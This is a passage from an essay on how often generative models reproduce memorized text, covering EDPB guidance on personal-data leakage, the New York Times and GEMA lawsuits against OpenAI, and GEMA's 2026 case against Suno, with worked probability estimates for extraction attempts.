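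The EDPB lists factors that would help a regulator choose n, including cost, time and the available technology. A regulator could assume fewer queries for a tool that only employees can use than for a public model. As queries get cheaper, n should rise, so a model that passes today could fail later without any change to its weights.

For a public chatbot, n should also count queries from all users, not only those one attacker could make. Suppose the model reveals someone's address in one of every 100,000 answers to an ordinary question about them. If users ask that question a million times, about ten answers will contain the address, even if nobody was trying to extract it.

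Average leakage rates are of little use here, because the likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data. Sampling alone can't show that a model meets the strictest limit in the table. To be 99% confident that p_z is below 1 in 2.5 billion, a tester would need about 11 billion answers without a leak, for each piece of data and each prompt. A developer who has the weights and the training data can instead calculate p_z from the logits, but only for prompts they thought of. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested.

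In the opinion, the EDPB also tells regulators to consider people with direct access to the model. It says that measures applied to a model's outputs can make leaks through queries less likely without affecting direct extraction. Temperature and top-k settings are presumably such measures, so they could help an operator only with the part of the test that concerns queries. The training methods that regulators should look for include differential privacy, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the decoder.

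### Tens of thousands of attempts

In copyright cases, AI companies have cited the number of attempts in their defence. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. In a February 2024 motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce them. It also objected that the prompts contained parts of the articles.

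If the total was, say, 30,000, each published example took 300 attempts on average. That average wouldn't show how hard any particular article was to extract, because some may have taken one attempt and others thousands.

The number of attempts could matter for fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. One factor is harm to the market for the original, and a chatbot that produces an article once in 300 attempts is a poor substitute for a subscription. In April 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims proceed, but at that stage a US court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't settle how many attempts were needed. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, which could give a much better idea of how often ordinary users receive copied articles.

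A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that whether a model contains a copy of a text doesn't depend on how many attempts it takes to extract it. They define a text as memorized if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. On this view, training puts the copy in the model, and a determined user only reveals it. How often the model reproduces the text depends on the design of the whole system, including the decoding settings.

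Probability still matters even under this argument, because unrestricted sampling gives every text some chance of appearing, including texts the model never saw. "Possible" therefore needs a probability threshold. The choice of threshold can change the answer a lot, as it did for *The Da Vinci Code*, where most of the memorized text was impractical for an attacker to extract.

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

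In November 2025, Munich's regional court (Landgericht München I) ruled on a similar dispute brought by GEMA, which manages music rights. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine German songs, using simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?", and received recognizable but altered versions. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's outputs.

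Decoding randomness played a large part in the arguments in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA said that a trained model always computes the same probabilities for the same input, and that OpenAI adds randomness afterwards and could turn it off. It claimed that the models contained the complete lyrics and that random decoding had caused the changes in the output. OpenAI replied that the probabilities don't exist until a user enters a prompt. It also said that the outputs were inconsistent, and that GEMA had provoked them by testing its prompts repeatedly and setting up some of the chatbots as "experts in song lyrics".

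Neither account is entirely convincing. The weights determine the probabilities for every possible prompt, apart from rounding noise, even if nobody has computed them. But GEMA also said that memorized tokens often have probabilities near 100%, so sampling would rarely change them. If each token of a 200-token lyric had a probability of 99.9%, the model would reproduce the whole lyric unchanged about 82% of the time. Some of the errors therefore probably came from what the model had learned, not from the sampler.

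The court didn't need to resolve this. It held that storing a work as "mere probability values" can still be copying, just as saving music as a compressed MP3 is. It was enough that the model could generate likely token sequences that recognizably reproduced the lyrics. The texts were too long and complex for chance to be a plausible explanation.

OpenAI gave the court a riddle to show that a user can provoke almost any output. The riddle had 13 questions whose answers, put together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this helped GEMA. The riddle supplies the lyrics piece by piece, whereas a song title contains almost none of them, so the rest must come from the model.

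LG München I held that a stored version of a work is a copy even if the work is difficult to make perceptible. The court said this holds even when retrieval requires special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters, but noted that Raue disagrees in a legal commentary. The difficulty might instead affect whether the work is available to the public. The court also pointed to further outputs for all nine songs, which would satisfy a repeatability requirement if the law had one.

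The user's effort did matter to who was responsible for the outputs. The court held OpenAI liable because it controlled them, but accepted that this control can pass to a user who provokes an output. Simple prompts don't transfer control, but sending thousands of altered requests, as in some of the book-extraction experiments, might.

Legal scholars are divided on the ruling. In lecture slides, Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters don't represent any particular work. Peukert is right that nobody can identify a particular set of parameters as one song, but the weights do contain information about particular works, because the extraction experiments show that the same weights can make one text very likely and a comparable unseen text practically impossible. These measurements can't settle whether that is enough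 to make the model a copy, which is a question of law.

### 338 identical prompts

GEMA won a second case in the same court on July 31, 2026, against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. This time the judgment, LG München I (2026), records how many attempts GEMA made. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but no melody, and repeated the same prompt up to 176 times. Each attempt produced two recordings.

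For each song, GEMA submitted the recording that showed the infringement most clearly. The last column of the table shows the probability of a matching recording on each try that would give GEMA a 50% chance of getting at least one.

| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings | Chance per recording for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 0.2% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 0.3% |
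| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 2.4% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 2.8% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 4.2% |
| "Mambo No. 5" | 4 | 8 | 8.3% |

One match among eight recordings is much better evidence of frequent copying than one among 352. The true rates could be far higher than those in the table, because GEMA said its other prompts had also produced infringing recordings. A count of all the matches, rather than just the best example, would have shown how often Suno reproduces each song.

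An ordinary customer could afford even the largest of these totals. Suno's $10 monthly subscription included 500 songs, enough for all 352 recordings of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" if each recording counts as one song. The $30 subscription included 2,000 songs, which would have covered all 676 recordings in one month.

The parties agreed that the randomness occurs outside the model, in the step that chooses a token. The court prohibited Suno from storing the songs in Germany as parameters of the two model versions at issue, and from reproducing altered versions of the songs in its outputs. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de on the day of the decision, the Suno judgment was not yet final and OpenAI's appeal in the lyrics case was still pending.
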